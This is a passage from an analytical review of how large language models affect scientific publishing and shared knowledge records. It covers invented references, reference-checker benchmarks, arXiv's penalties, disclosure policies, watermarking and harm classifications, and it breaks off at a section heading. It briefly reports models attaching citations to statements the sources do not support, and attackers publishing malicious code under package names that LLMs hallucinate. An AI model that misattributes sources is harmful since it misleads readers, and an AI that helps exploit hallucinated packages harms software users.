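*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between 2018 and June 2024. It used word patterns in the abstracts to estimate when each author began using an LLM, then compared the author's output with that of similar authors who didn't use one. LLM users' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The increase was largest, at up to 89%, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom have to write in a second language. Some authors may have started using an LLM because they already had more papers to write, so LLMs may not have caused the whole increase.

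Reviewers can also no longer use complex prose as a rough guide to quality. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without an LLM, but less likely if they were written with an LLM's help. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. They worry that editors will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would hurt many of the people LLMs help most.

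Some reviewers now have an LLM write their reports. This can hide a decline in human reviewing, because an editor who counts completed reviews sees no change even if nobody has read the paper closely. But an LLM may notice errors that a tired reviewer would miss, so the harm depends on whether it assists the reviewer's reading or replaces it.

Checking is becoming a bottleneck earlier in research as well. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but also that they had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. AI speeds up analysis, coding and writing, but Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that it helps less in the laboratory. Most of the survey team works for Google or Google DeepMind, which have an interest in reporting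 that AI saves time, but less of one in reporting a backlog. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also lists keeping peer review working among the problems that need new approaches.

People could spend the time AI saves on more checking. They already spend some of it that way, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), though much of this is checking the AI's own work. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists put most of the saved time into more research, which also needs checking.

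*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied how 1,819 scientists used ChatGPT and found that they followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task required expertise. This is only a rough measure of checking, because it includes requests for clarification and misses any checks the scientists made elsewhere.

A small trial with climate scientists is more encouraging. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), all those surveyed said AI had made them at least twice as fast, yet they still added most of the final report's content themselves. They were experts on a closely watched project, so other users may be less careful. Wikipedia's editors can also use AI to repair articles. Wikipedia bans LLM-generated text but still allows editors to copyedit their own writing with AI, and error-finding tools could help each volunteer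 fix more mistakes.

### Are scientists studying fewer topics?

An error is likely to last longer in a subject that few people study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in January 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But samples of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of other papers, and AI use was associated with 22% less engagement between scientists. AI work was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, which may leave fewer people to notice mistakes in other areas.

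But AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so their narrower range can't have narrowed science as a whole by anything like 4.63%. Most of the data also concern older kinds of machine learning, and the results for LLMs are preliminary. *Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) found that research using AI tended to be more novel and more cited. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) looked for changes in scientific writing and concluded that the overall effect of LLMs on research was still limited.

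Scientists seem to be reading a wider range of work. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine Bing in 2023, the rate at which people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books rose 26% relative to the rate for those who came from Google. They also opened newer and less-cited papers. Authors' citations shifted slightly in the same direction when they adopted LLMs. The data on what people opened are better evidence than the citations that more of the literature is being read, because authors often cite papers they haven't read.

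## Which defences work, and how well?

Software that looks up cited works catches most invented references, but it also flags many real ones, so people have to check its results. Tools that test whether a source supports a claim are much less reliable, although unsupported claims are more common than invented references.

### Looking up whether a cited work exists

A reference checker splits each reference into fields such as title, authors, year and DOI, and searches for them in bibliographic databases. Three measures of how well it works are recall, the share of bad references it catches; the false-alarm rate, the share of good references it flags; and precision, the share of its flags that are right.

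In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested checkers on 2,526 references with 14 kinds of error, from a made-up DOI to a title that differs from the real one by a word or two. They argue that the false-alarm rate matters most, because bad references are rare and someone has to check every flagged reference. The table applies their measured rates to 1,000 references, with 20 bad ones (2%), the share they consider realistic for a conference.

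| Checker | Recall | False-alarm rate | Bad references caught (of 20) | Good references flagged (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 22% | 4% | 4 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 48% | 5% | 10 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 92% | 16% | 18 | 158 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 19 | 468 |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 20 | 36 |

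Giving LLMs access to databases did not solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate more than tripled, because the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, and every database has gaps. The arrangement in the last row avoids this by sending the LLM only the references that a simpler program can't settle. But Kim and colleagues developed that program alongside the benchmark, so they treat its result as an upper limit.

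Reference checks are less reliable for recent papers. GPT-5.1, working from memory, wrongly flagged 41% of the real references in the main test but 76% of those to papers from 2024 and 2025, most of which were published after its training data ended. Databases also take time to add new papers.

Another checker, CiteTracer, did better than its rivals in a test by its developers. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) reports 94% precision and 99.8% recall on references extracted from PDFs, against 67% and 68% for GPTZero's commercial checker. CiteTracer also flagged 796 of 807 invented references that the organisers of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, had confirmed. But nearly half the references in the PDF test were bad, and precision would be lower where bad references are rarer. CiteTracer wrongly classed 69 of 1,015 good references as hallucinated. At that rate, if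 only 2% of references were bad, fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right.

Independent tests show weaker results. Badalova and Mayr tried five free tools on 104 references, 33 of them problematic, from three documents. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. Hallucinator was the most precise tool: 51% of its flags were correct, and it caught 88% of the bad references. In Li and colleagues' PDF test it caught only 27%, partly because it relies on titles and authors and so misses errors in other fields. A tool's score therefore depends heavily on which errors the testers include. *CiteAudit* (2026), another benchmark, notes that many checkers are proprietary, so outsiders cannot reproduce their results.

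Large audits have had the same trouble with precision. Reviewers upheld only 29% of the flags from Xu and colleagues' software. Flags are more convincing when a paper has many of them because, as Sakai and colleagues point out, software seldom misreads many references in the same paper. An editor with little time could therefore start with the papers that have the most flags.

### Preventing and repairing bad references

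Preventing an error when a reference is added is easier than finding it later. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) describes a tool that lets an LLM search DBLP, a computer science database, but copies the chosen entry straight from the database into the author's file, so the LLM can't corrupt it. Given 104 vague descriptions of papers, the tool produced a perfect entry 83% of the time, compared with 47% when the LLM searched DBLP but typed out the entries itself, and 28% when it used ordinary web search. About 16% of the tool's entries were accurate records of the wrong paper, usually because the description fitted several papers.

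A similar method can repair existing entries. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three LLMs with web search to write BibTeX entries for 931 papers. Only 51% were correct in every field. That rose to 78% after the models revised the entries against official records. The revision introduced new errors into fewer than 1% of the fields, but when the models searched and revised in a single step, they introduced nearly six times as many.

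Web addresses are even simpler to check. Rao and colleagues gave LLMs a small program that tests whether a link works, and the share of dead links in GPT-5.1's answers fell from 16% to 0.6%. The smaller GPT-5-nano ran the same program but kept proposing links already flagged as dead, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

### Why phantom entries could defeat these checks

Looking up a reference in a database is a reliable check only if the database excludes fake works. Google Scholar already has entries for works that exist only in other papers' reference lists, and fake papers on the repository Zenodo have working DOIs. Xu and colleagues warn that invented references add nonexistent papers to the citation network and distort measures of researchers' influence.

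The best remedy for false alarms makes contaminated databases a bigger problem. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack it, or if its details contradict a known record. That protects authors who cite obscure work, but one contaminated database can then be enough to let an invented reference through. CiteTracer stops searching once it has enough evidence that a reference is real, and stores the reference to speed up later checks. If it wrongly accepts an invented reference once, it could therefore accept the same reference in every later paper that cites it.

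Checkers could reduce this risk by ignoring entries that rest only on other papers' citations, and by looking at who registered a DOI and when. Registration dates exposed the Zenodo papers. These checks would not stop a fraudster who publishes fake papers and waits for them to age.

### Penalties and screening

arXiv, the preprint site, has turned to punishment. Authors risk a one-year suspension if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked LLM output, such as an invented reference or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv finds suspect papers with an algorithm and through readers' complaints. Suspended authors can apply to return, but some must first submit work that has passed peer review, typically three times. heise online reports that a moderator must document each violation, that arXiv must confirm it internally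 before imposing a ban, and that authors can appeal.

The high standard of proof protects honest authors from unreliable checkers, but it also limits the ban's reach. A ban deters people only if they expect to be caught, and before this ban most nonexistent references got past arXiv's moderators. Research integrity experts welcomed the policy but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that suitable tools exist but take a lot of work to test and install, and soon go out of date.

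In October 2026 arXiv also limited each author to two submissions a month (澎湃新闻, 2026). Gault (2026) writes in 404 Media that submissions had doubled in two years and moderators were struggling to keep up. The limit has not yet reduced the total. arXiv received 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit also affects careful and careless authors alike.

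Conferences have gone further than most journals. ICLR 2026 ran an automated reference checker and rejected 647 submissions for fabricated references before reviewers had to read them. Kim and colleagues note that ICLR also reported a significant false-positive rate, so staff had to verify the flags. Such screening stops bad references before other authors can copy them.

Publishers have done much less about papers already in print. Topaz and colleagues audited biomedical papers for *The Lancet* and found that publishers had not responded to 98.4% of those with fabricated references, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The team recommends checking references automatically before peer review, screening published papers, and giving fabricated references their own category in research-integrity databases.

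### Do disclosure rules change what authors do?

Most journals have responded to AI mainly by asking authors to disclose its use. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in *PNAS* in February 2026) examined 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, and nearly all of those policies allowed AI use if authors disclosed it. He and Bu estimated the amount of AI-written text from word patterns in abstracts and found that it grew equally fast in journals with and without a policy.

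Few authors followed journal policies on disclosing AI use. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text was searched, 76 (0.1%) disclosed using AI for writing. The rate rose to 0.43% in early 2025, but by then about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. About 70% of journals had a policy, and they published two-thirds of the papers with disclosures, which is roughly what we would expect if policies made no difference.

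The evidence on what policies could achieve is weaker. He and Bu don't know when each journal introduced its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers in the study. They searched for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgments sections, but a few journals collect them in a cover letter or submission form. Most of the policies also didn't aim to reduce AI use, so its growth doesn't show that they failed.

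Disclosing AI use makes the scholarly record more reliable only if somebody acts on the disclosure. An author who declares that ChatGPT helped with the text may still have pasted in an invented reference. An editor could use the declaration to decide which papers to check more closely, but authors who expect this have a reason not to disclose.

### Checking whether a source supports the claim

Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder than checking whether the source exists. A claim checker has to identify what a sentence attributes to its source, find the relevant passages and judge whether they support it. Every reference to the 1980 letter on opioid addiction would pass an existence check, but a claim checker might detect that the letter covered only hospital patients.

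*Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 models check citations. Three experts labelled 1,444 citations in information science as accurate, a minor error or a major error. The researchers scored the models by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results, with 1 as a perfect score. Earlier methods searched the source using the citing sentence unchanged. The new method first has an LLM cut anything the source isn't meant to support and restate the rest as "The study…". This raised the share of relevant passages found from 50% to 64%.

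The average score rose from about 0.46 to 0.56, and the best model reached 0.69. CiteTracer's equivalent score for spotting bad references was 0.97 or higher. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is large. Even when people had selected the passages and rewritten the claims, the best score was only 0.75, so finding the right passages is only part of the difficulty. Most of the LLMs were small or cheap versions, so stronger models may do better. The final test had only 144 citations, and even the experts didn't always agree on the labels.

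LLMs do better with narrow questions. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 Turbo answered eight set questions about weather-modelling papers with 86–98% accuracy. It also cites evidence that a model can attach a citation to a statement whether or not the statement came from the cited passage. A neatly placed citation is therefore weak evidence that the source supports the statement.

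A claim checker can be useful at lower accuracy than a tool that looks for invented references, because the errors it looks for are more common. Suppose a tool catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of good references. If 8% of references seriously misrepresent their source, as in medical journals before LLMs, about 41% of its flags will be right. If the same tool looked for invented references, at the 0.27% rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for biomedical papers, about 2% of its flags would be right. But claim checkers need the full text of the source, which is often behind a paywall, and a specialist has to judge the difficult cases.

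### Using AI to find other errors

AI can also look for mistakes in a paper's own reasoning and numbers. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Running several systems is worthwhile because they missed different errors, and together they found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information. Noticing an omission requires knowing what the paper should contain.

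Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so we don't know how much time an author or editor would waste on wrong flags. The planted errors may also differ from the ones researchers make.

In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi and colleagues used an LLM to estimate how many errors published AI papers contain. No answer key exists for real papers, so human experts have to confirm what the LLM finds. This can be demanding. For example, they discussed with another researcher whether several of the proofs in their examples were correct.

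Authors could use the LLMs that find errors in old papers to check their own work before publication. Correcting errors then would take less work, since the author knows the research and nobody has yet built on it. But an LLM can check only what the paper reports. If a laboratory used mislabelled cells or invented consistent data, the text may contain no mistakes.

### What computer-checked proofs can settle

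Mathematics has a much stronger safeguard in proof checkers, which are programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Writing a proof in enough detail for a checker used to take so long that mathematicians seldom did it for large results.

AI systems can now write proofs in a form that software can check, which makes it more practical to recheck old results. The classification of finite simple groups shows why this could be worthwhile. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof runs to more than 10,000 pages, more than most mathematicians could check. The project's leaders announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled only in 2004. A proof checker would have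 rejected the proof until somebody supplied the missing part.

Other long proofs that specialists rely on could also contain gaps or errors that computer checking could expose. Unlike the error finders, a proof checker doesn't need an expert to confirm each result. People only have to check that the definitions and final statement mean what mathematicians intend, which is far less work than reading the proof.

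An empirical claim can't be checked in the same way, because it depends on facts about the world. A program could confirm that a statistical result follows from a table of measurements, but it couldn't tell whether a flask contained liver cells or HeLa cells, whether a survey respondent was a person, or whether unpublished trials had found the opposite. Someone would have to inspect the cells, contact the respondent or find the missing trials.

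### Tracing where text and images came from

Another defence is to record a file's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it was changed. With content credentials, a camera or editing program attaches a record of its actions to the file and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the record and that the file hasn't changed since.

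A valid signature doesn't prove that the content is true. A signed photograph may have a misleading caption, and a laboratory instrument can sign accurate measurements of the wrong cells. Credentials are also easy to lose, since they don't transfer when someone copies a paragraph into another document. Until most honest material has them, readers can infer very little from a missing credential.

Watermarking puts a hidden signal in AI output itself. In a common design, the model uses a secret rule to divide its vocabulary in half before choosing each word, and slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but someone who knows the rule can count the favoured words. Ordinary text should contain about 50%. If 140 out of 200 words are favoured, the probability that this happened by chance is below one in ten million. A 25-word reference is too short for this test, because chance alone would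 produce 18 or more favoured words about 2% of the time. Paraphrasing or translating the text can remove the watermark, and people can use models that don't add one.

AI-text detectors need no cooperation from developers because they look for patterns typical of AI writing. They sometimes flag human text, as they have on Wikipedia. He and Bu warn that their method may mistake formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, for AI output. They used it only to estimate totals across many papers, which is safer than judging individual authors.

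Watermarks and detectors don't test whether text is accurate. Badalova and Mayr point out that a general detector can't check whether a reference exists. Both people and AI produce accurate and inaccurate text, so evidence of AI use is at best a reason to look more closely.

### Keeping copies from before ChatGPT

Text from before late 2022 is almost all human, so dated copies of old web pages, encyclopedias and papers are becoming more valuable. Researchers need them as a baseline to estimate how many references are invented and how often AI detectors wrongly flag human writing. Developers can mix old text into their training data, which greatly reduced the damage in experiments on model collapse. Editors can use dated copies to spot circular sourcing.

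An archive is only useful if its dates are reliable, so someone other than the author has to record them. Coverage also matters, because some real pages disappear before anyone archives them, and Rao and colleagues' method would count dead links to those pages as invented.

Training a model only on text from before 2022 would avoid AI pollution, but that text omits later discoveries. It also contains older errors, including the studies that used mislabelled cells and the altered gene names.

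### What each defence changes, and who pays

In the earlier model of a growing record, the long-run share of errors depends on how many new items bring in fresh errors (the inflow), how fast authors copy old errors, and how fast people correct them. Most of the defences reduce the inflow.

| Defence | Main effect | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Copying references straight from a database | less inflow | authors and toolmakers |
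| Screening references before publication | less inflow and copying | publishers, conference staff and volunteers |
| arXiv's ban | less inflow, if it deters authors | arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators |
| Disclosure rules | no measured effect on AI use | authors |
| Claim checkers and error finders | less inflow before publication, more correction after it | authors, editors and specialists |
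| Computer-checked proofs | less inflow and more correction, in mathematics only | AI companies and mathematicians |
| Content credentials and watermarks | less inflow, if readers and editors check them | device makers and AI developers |
| AI-text detectors | less inflow, with some false accusations | editors, teachers and people wrongly accused |
| Archives | less copying of AI text into new models, easier correction | libraries and non-profit archives |

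In the model's main example, 1.7% of items are eventually wrong. Halving the inflow of fresh errors would reduce this to 0.8%, while halving the copying rate or doubling the correction rate would reduce it to 1.0%. These differences depend on the made-up numbers, but preventing errors also takes less effort than correcting them. An author can export a reference from a database in seconds, whereas correcting one in print takes several people far longer, as it did with the dental paper that cited Cabanac.

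Much of the burden now falls on people who gained nothing from the careless use of AI. Sigurðsson says the growing number of papers held back for review puts a major strain on arXiv's staff and volunteers. Automated screening also makes work for honest authors, who may have to prove that an obscure source exists. Publishers could require authors to submit references exported from a database, except for works that no database lists. This would move most of the work back to the people who add the references and leave editors with a much shorter list to check by hand.

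## Is this a distinct category of AI harm?

Existing categories of AI harm cover only part of the damage to shared records. Invented references are mostly a reliability problem. Depletion and the loss of variety are harder to classify, because they can happen even if every AI system gives true and useful answers.

### Four tests

Classifications of AI risk often start from the cause. In misuse, someone uses an AI system to do harm. In an accident, the system fails at its task. A system with misaligned goals pursues something its developers didn't intend. Damage to shared records is a good candidate for a separate category if it passes four tests:

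- Cause: it can happen without misuse, an accident or misaligned goals.
- Victim: it damages a resource that many people share, as well as or instead of the person using the AI.
- Time course: ordinary incident reporting, which logs individual events, would miss it.
- Remedy: it needs measures that nobody would take just to prevent other AI harms.

The four ways a record can get worse pass these tests to different degrees:

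| | Separate cause | Shared victim | Missed by incident reports | Own remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented material | rarely | yes | mostly | partly |
| Distorted material | rarely | yes | yes | partly |
| Lost variety | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Depletion | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An invented reference usually begins as an accident, because the user wanted a real paper. Fraudsters who upload fake papers in bulk are misusing AI. Accident and misuse can also combine. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) point out that LLMs sometimes hallucinate the same nonexistent software package repeatedly, so attackers can publish malicious code under that name. More reliable models would reduce invention and distortion along with many other AI failures. Removing entries for nonexistent papers from search indexes is a more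 specific remedy.

Depletion is different because it requires neither malfunction nor misuse. When a programmer gets a correct answer from a chatbot, the loss is a public question and answer that nobody wrote, so there is no event to report. The remedies, such as paying moderators or encouraging people to publish their solutions, have little to do with making AI safer in the usual sense.

The best evidence is for invented references, which are the least distinctive harm. Researchers have counted them across millions of papers, but the evidence for depletion is strong only for Stack Overflow.

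### Why authors skip checks that would benefit everyone

Economists explain damage to shared resources with the example of a common pasture. Each herder keeps all the profit from an extra cow but bears only part of the damage to the grass, so together they graze too many. Unchecked AI text creates a similar problem because the author saves time while readers bear most of the harm from the errors.

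Suppose that an author needs 40 minutes to check a reference list that contains one invented reference. If it stays in, 30 readers will each waste 10 minutes looking for the paper. The author's own expected cost, mainly the small chance of having to issue a correction, is equivalent to 5 minutes. Checking would save everyone together 265 minutes, but the author has no selfish reason to do it. In general, this problem arises when

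author's expected cost < cost of checking < author's expected cost + cost to everyone else

Before LLMs, authors usually did not need to check separately that a cited work existed, because they had found it in a library or database. Copying references from other papers weakened this safeguard. LLMs weaken it further because they can produce a reference that nobody has ever looked up.

Penalties such as arXiv's one-year ban make carelessness riskier for authors. arXiv's limit of two submissions a month works more like a grazing limit on a shared pasture, since it restricts how much each author can use a common resource. Neither rewards careful authors, whose reference lists look the same as everyone else's.

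The comparison with a pasture isn't exact, because reading an encyclopedia doesn't use it up. Bad entries use up reviewers' and moderators' time and readers' justified trust. Depletion is a different economic problem from pollution, in which too few people contribute to something that everyone can use for free. Fining polluters wouldn't bring back contributors, so a policy based on the commons argument needs at least two parts, one to deter pollution and one to support contributions.

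The same reasoning applies to people who check other people's work. In *Epistemic Destabilization*, Singh (2025) describes editors who screen papers from AI summaries and legal clerks who rely on software to recommend precedents. Each shortcut is reasonable for someone short of time, but together they weaken checks that others depend on. Singh regards misinformation and hallucination as local errors, but this loss of checking capacity as a system-wide problem.

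Singh proposes to detect the problem by comparing growth rates:

resilience = growth in checking capacity − growth in output

A long period below zero would be a warning, but this measure can mislead. A journal that can review 1,000 papers a year and receives 500 can cope for some time even if submissions grow faster than its capacity. An overloaded journal would look healthy as soon as submissions stopped growing. Ma's condition, that the total work of checking must stay within the community's capacity, avoids both mistakes. Singh specifies tests that could prove the theory wrong but analyses no new data, so the theory remains untested.

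### Careless speech and the law

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call much of what LLMs produce "careless speech". They define it as text that answers a factual prompt, appears authoritative and has at least one of several defects, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The text may contain errors, rely on a single school of thought, leave out vital context, fail to signal uncertainty, lack references or cite sources that don't match what it says.

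Wachter and colleagues distinguish the immediate harm of a reader believing something wrong from a cumulative harm to society, which grows as people repeat careless speech and developers train new models on it. They compare the cumulative harm to the Scots edition of Wikipedia. A US teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote most of it by translating English word by word, and the mistakes went largely unnoticed because few people visited the site. When Wachter and colleagues later asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots, it wrote something like English with an accent.

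They argue that existing law largely misses the cumulative harm. Laws on libel, privacy and public safety address more immediate and tangible injuries. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects even incorrect statements as free expression, and it mainly binds public bodies rather than companies. Some sectors, such as advertising, have a duty to be accurate, but if an advertiser publishes an LLM's false claim about a product, the law generally holds the advertiser responsible, not the LLM's developer.

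They therefore propose a legal duty for developers to reduce careless speech. According to the University of Oxford (2024), developers would have to be open about training data and their models' limitations, and build fact-checking and confidence scores into their products. The most promising precedent they found is a German case in which a court held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. But this precedent may not extend to the harm that worries them most, because nobody in particular has an obvious claim, as a defamed person does, when an encyclopedia becomes slightly less reliable.

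Their definition is also very broad. An accurate answer that leaves out important context counts as careless speech, and many textbook passages would too if an LLM had written them. A court would need a narrower test. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about whether a particular answer qualifies.

### Skewed answers without a false statement

AI companies can also change what people learn by changing which sources their products use. In *Invisible Source Skew*, Klonick and DiResta (2026) use the title phrase for the gradual effect of routine company decisions about which sources to retrieve, maintain or buy. Each decision may be sensible, and none has to introduce a falsehood, but users can't see or challenge these decisions.

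The discussion site Reddit is their clearest example. According to the analytics company Promptwatch, Reddit averaged 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers from 18 July to 7 August 2026. Its share began to fall on 8 August, the day ChatGPT changed how it breaks up search queries, and averaged 0.52% from 14 to 17 August. Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain why. Reddit's share had also dropped in September 2025, from roughly 10% to 2%. Some analysts blamed a change in Google Search that stopped automated tools from retrieving 100 results at once, while the marketing company Semrush suspected that OpenAI had also rebalanced its sources.

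These figures show that the sources changed, but not that the answers got worse. Reddit contains first-hand experience that is hard to find elsewhere, but also plenty of bad advice. Measuring the harm would require comparing the accuracy and range of answers before and after such a change.

News shows a similar pattern. Digital Journal reports that the think tank IPPR tested four AI tools on news questions and found that ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, Britain's most popular and trusted news outlet. Answers that leave out the BBC can still be accurate, but they may give millions of people a different selection of news from the one they would choose themselves.

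Klonick and DiResta's second example fits depletion better. xAI's encyclopedia Grokipedia appears to have stopped updating its articles on 24 April 2026. More than three months later, over 13,000 suggested corrections were still waiting for review, and the site still described the actor Vincent Pastore as alive. Yet chatbots and AI search tools kept citing Grokipedia, and one analysis estimated about 356,000 citations. Their answers can contain plain errors because articles that were once correct have gone out of date.

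Klonick and DiResta's last example is more speculative. In August 2026, Google won a bankruptcy auction for the internal data of Spirit Airlines, including about 100 million emails, with a $10 million bid. Healthy companies rarely sell such records, so a model trained on them could learn how businesses work largely from those that failed. But the sale was not yet final when Klonick and DiResta wrote, and they don't know how Google would use the data.

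Companies selected sources long before AI. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) notes that earlier search engines and news aggregators also concentrated on a small number of popular outlets. Klonick and DiResta accept that the old gatekeepers weren't neutral, but point out that newspaper readers at least knew which newspaper they were reading. Someone who reads a chatbot's summary may not know which sources it used or that the selection of sources recently changed.

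### Harms that reinforce each other

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper et al., 2026) argues that AI threatens people's collective ability to form accurate beliefs in three ways. AI can persuade and manipulate people. It encourages cognitive offloading, in which people leave mental work to a tool and may lose the skill. Feedback between people and AI systems, or between AI systems, can also narrow the range of ideas they draw on.

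They conclude that these mechanisms probably amplify one another. For example, people who get out of practice at judging sources will miss more errors, which can then enter the text that trains the next model. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a loop with even less human involvement, in which an AI system reports news that other AI systems take in and spread. The evidence is stronger for the separate mechanisms than for the claim that they compound. To support that claim, researchers would have to show that the mechanisms do more damage together than the total each would do alone.

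In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) extends this kind of reasoning to existential risks, which could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. People usually imagine a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. Kasirzadeh proposes an accumulative alternative, in which many smaller harms build up and interact until society is so fragile that a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

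Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems negligible. The comparison supports treating slow-building harms as a separate category, because a regulator who judges each event on its own would never see a reason to act. Kasirzadeh also warns of "risk fragmentation", in which specialists in social harms and specialists in catastrophes use separate frameworks and miss dangers that build up between their fields.

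### Is it an old problem under a new name?

The simplest objection is that people were already degrading shared sources of knowledge without LLMs. Authors copied references, laboratories shared mislabelled cells, and a teenager filled the Scots Wikipedia with mistakes. Serious miscitations were already far more common in medical journals than invented references were in 2025. On this view, AI has added to an old problem, and the existing remedies will be enough if people apply them more widely.

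But a larger volume can have a different effect when checking capacity is limited. A reviewer with time to examine ten papers properly might examine them all badly if given twenty. Depletion also differs from added pollution because it reduces the number of people who check. The objection is strongest against treating invented references as a new kind of harm.

A related view treats the harm as a form of misinformation, and some researchers think people exaggerate AI's effect on misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that demand limits its spread more than supply does. False stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, yet the average internet user sees very few of them. Most consumption comes from a small group that seeks them out, often because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan. Using AI to produce more false stories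 doesn't give people more attention for them.

They argue similarly that AI can also improve the quality of reliable news, which people consume far more of. For misinformation to gain the advantage, AI would therefore have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content. This is a good reason to doubt that a flood of fake news will transform public opinion, at least in the wealthy democracies where most of their evidence comes from.

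The argument is weaker for reference works. Someone who opens a medical review wants accurate information, and an invented reference reaches them because they trust the journal. In this case, demand for reliable sources spreads the error. Simon and colleagues didn't discuss this possibility in detail, but they wrote in 2023 that they saw no clear route for the mistakes of well-intentioned AI users to spread and seriously endanger society. Invented references have since moved from chatbots to published papers and then to search indexes, which shows that such mistakes can spread but not that they endanger society.

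Their evidence also concerns what people read, where AI's effect isn't always bad. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an experiment in which people learned as much about political issues from an LLM as from a Google search. It also mentions research suggesting that LLM summaries may leave people with shallower knowledge.

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote rejects the prediction that deepfakes, realistic videos made with AI, will suddenly destroy our ability to learn from recordings. Photographers have long faked pictures. In 1869, after William Mumler sold portraits that seemed to show ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph again. Two years later, Eugène Appert used actors and pasted-on heads to create scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune.

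Photography survived as a source of knowledge largely because people changed their behaviour. In the 1880s, American journalists openly invented details to make stories more colourful, and "fake" was a neutral term for the technique. By the late 1890s, they had begun to build a professional identity around accuracy, and "faker" became an insult. News photographers later adopted the same standards. Habgood-Coote concludes that we trust photographs because we trust the practices of the people who take, edit and publish them. Deepfakes make those practices less reliable, but only by degrees.

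Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes are a serious threat because they reduce how much information a video carries. Habgood-Coote replies that this, too, is a change of degree. The two views are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest, and a change of degree can still do serious damage.

Habgood-Coote gives good reason to reject the word "apocalypse", but his explanation shows how a slower decline could happen. If trust in a record depends on people who follow and enforce good practices, losing those people makes the record less trustworthy even if nobody fakes anything. Photojournalism took decades to establish its norms, and many readers saw faked pictures during that time. He is right, though, that technology alone won't solve a social problem, since a reference checker does little good if publishers ignore its results.

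A final objection is that academic incentives are to blame. Universities reward people for publishing many papers, so researchers cut corners, and AI is only the latest way to do it. These incentives explain much about paper mills and formulaic studies. But before 2022, the pressure to publish was already strong and the share of unmatched references was fairly stable, so that pressure alone can't explain the later rise. It also can't explain unsupported text on Wikipedia or the decline of Stack Overflow, because contributors to those sites rarely gain academic credit. Changing the incentives might still be the best remedy for the scholarly record, even if AI caused the increase.

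### Where current classifications put it

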